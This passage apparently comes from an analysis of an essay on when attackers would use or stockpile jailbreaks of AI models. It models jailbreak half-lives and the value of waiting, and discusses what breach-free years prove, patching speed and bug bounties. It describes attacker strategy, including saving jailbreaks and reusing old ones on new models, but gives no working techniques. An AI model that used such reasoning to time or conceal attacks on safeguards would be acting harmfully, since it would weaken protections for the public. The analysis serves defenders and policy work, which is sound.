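The assumption that each doubling adds the same value is much less well supported than the estimate of the doubling time. The essay notes that value could level off or grow faster. The table shows how much this matters when $h$ is 12 months and $T$ is 4.3.

| How the value of misuse grows | Best wait | Half-life below which the attacker doesn't wait |
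|---|---|---|
| One more unit with each doubling | 13 months | 3.0 months |
| One more unit with the first doubling, then nothing | 4.3 months | 3.0 months |
| Twice as much with each doubling | No limit | 4.3 months |
| No growth | None | Any |

The value of a scam message might level off, because the message can't become much more persuasive once it reads like a real one. The value of hacking might grow faster if each improvement opens up more valuable targets. If value grows exponentially and the half-life is 12 months, the expected value keeps rising for as long as the attacker waits, so only impatience or an event outside the model would prompt an attack.

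The no-growth case can arise when attackers also have access to open-weight models. A jailbreak of the best closed model is then worth only what that model adds over the open-weight ones. If open-weight models stay the same number of months behind, and each doubling adds one unit of value, that extra value stays constant and the attacker has no reason to wait.

A jailbreak can also gain its value all at once. If an attacker's plan needs a capability that models will reach in ten months, the jailbreak is worthless for that plan until then, so the attacker will wait however short its half-life is. Faster patching still helps because it lowers the chance that the jailbreak lasts that long, from 56% with a half-life of 12 months to 10% with a half-life of 3 months.

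The time horizon is a poor measure of misuse value. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Equal proportional increases correspond more closely to equal steps in difficulty at the longer horizons of recent models. But METR's tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, so we can learn little from them about how useful a model would be for fraud or biological weapons.

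### What waiting attackers mean for spending

Cutting a jailbreak's half-life from 12 months to 6 lowers its expected value to the attacker from 1.9 to 1.2. It also brings the attack forward from 13 months to about 4. A developer that patches faster could therefore see more attacks in the following year, though they would do less harm because models are weaker at that earlier point.

Fixing a jailbreak after someone uses it does not block others that attackers have kept secret, unless the fix covers a whole family of similar techniques. To reduce how long secret jailbreaks keep working, a developer has to keep searching for them and improving its safeguards even when nobody seems to be attacking.

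A year without a serious breach is weaker evidence of strong safeguards if attackers may be saving their jailbreaks for later. Suppose a developer thinks its safeguards are equally likely to be strong or weak. Strong safeguards would go a year without a serious breach 95% of the time, and weak ones would do so 10% of the time if attackers use their jailbreaks immediately. A year without a serious breach would then raise the probability that the safeguards are strong from 50% to 90%. But if there is a 60% chance that the attackers who can break weak safeguards are saving their jailbreaks, weak safeguards would go a year without a serious breach 64% of the time, and such a year would raise the probability only to 60%.

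According to the essay, it is reasonably likely that some well-funded groups are stockpiling jailbreaks, but this is inferred from their incentives. Many misusers have little reason to wait. Someone who can find a new universal jailbreak for \$58 in query charges, as FAR.AI estimated for Grok 4.5, loses little by using the current one today. Criminals also need income. An attacker who values money a year from now half as much as money today behaves as if a 12-month half-life were 6 months, and would wait about 4 months instead of 13. Saving a jailbreak makes the most sense for patient attackers, such as intelligence agencies, when it works on the models that are hardest to break.

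### How long do jailbreaks last?

There is little public evidence on how long jailbreaks last. Anthropic had a new classifier ready for Fable 5 within three weeks of the US government's export controls. Nobody would save a jailbreak for later if they all lasted only three weeks, but this fix was probably faster than most, because the company knew exactly what to fix and its best public model was offline until it did. The search for new jailbreaks also starts quickly. The AI Security Institute's testers got harmful answers from Fable 5 within hours.

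At the other extreme, the essay cites an estimate that unknown software vulnerabilities last a median of about five years before anyone discovers and discloses them. A jailbreak with that half-life would be worth saving for almost seven years. Jailbreaks probably don't last nearly as long, partly because developers replace their models every few months.

Some jailbreaks carry over to new models, and the essay points out that new models are sometimes vulnerable to very common ones. 0DIN's *One jailbreak made headlines* describes how the company, which pays researchers for jailbreaks, tests every model against every jailbreak that has ever worked. It already had 11 for Fable 5 before the one that led to the suspension became public. That is good evidence that several people can find ways past the same safeguards without the public knowing. Calculating the share of older jailbreaks that still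 work on new models would also require the number that failed.

Jailbreak survival probably varies by domain too, since biology was the only domain in which FAR.AI's count of universal jailbreaks fell to zero between Grok 4.3 and 4.5. A developer that estimated a single half-life for all misuse could be badly wrong about the domain that matters most.

### What bug bounties pay

Bug bounties, which are rewards for reporting weaknesses, let a developer learn about a jailbreak without suffering an attack. Anthropic offered up to \$25,000 for a verified universal jailbreak of the classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet (*Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*). In July 2026, OpenAI was offering up to \$50,000 for one that got past its biological safeguards (Pakistan Today, *Pakistani AI Researchers*, 2026). Gray Swan relaunched its public contest in October with \$300,000 in prizes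 for jailbreaking leading models (Kahn, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, 2026).

Reports of ordinary security flaws can earn more. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reported that OpenAI now pays up to $172,000 for exceptional critical findings in its general programme. All these figures are maximums or totals, so they don't show what a typical jailbreak report earns.

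The timing model gives a rough idea of whom a bounty could persuade. If someone willing to misuse a jailbreak finds one with a half-life of 12 months, saving it is worth 1.9 times as much as using it now. A \$50,000 bounty is then the better offer only if immediate use would bring in less than about \$26,000. With a half-life of 3 months, the bounty is better if immediate use would bring in less than \$50,000.

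Bounties may do more good by attracting honest researchers, who can find the same jailbreak that an attacker is saving. Suppose the developer's own improvements alone would give the jailbreak a half-life of 12 months, and outside researchers' reports alone would give it a half-life of 6 months. Together they give it a half-life of 4 months. Adding the reports cuts the attacker's best wait from 13 months to about six weeks, and waiting is then worth only 4% more than attacking immediately.

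Bounty programmes could also provide the missing evidence on how long jailbreaks last, but little of it becomes public. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* requires participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Anthropic opened a separate programme for cyber jailbreaks when it brought Fable 5 back.

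A developer could privately estimate the half-life of jailbreaks by keeping every reported one and retesting it on each new model. If 70 out of 100 still worked after six months, the half-life would be about 12 months. But the developer has had a chance to fix reported jailbreaks, so those that attackers have kept secret probably last longer.
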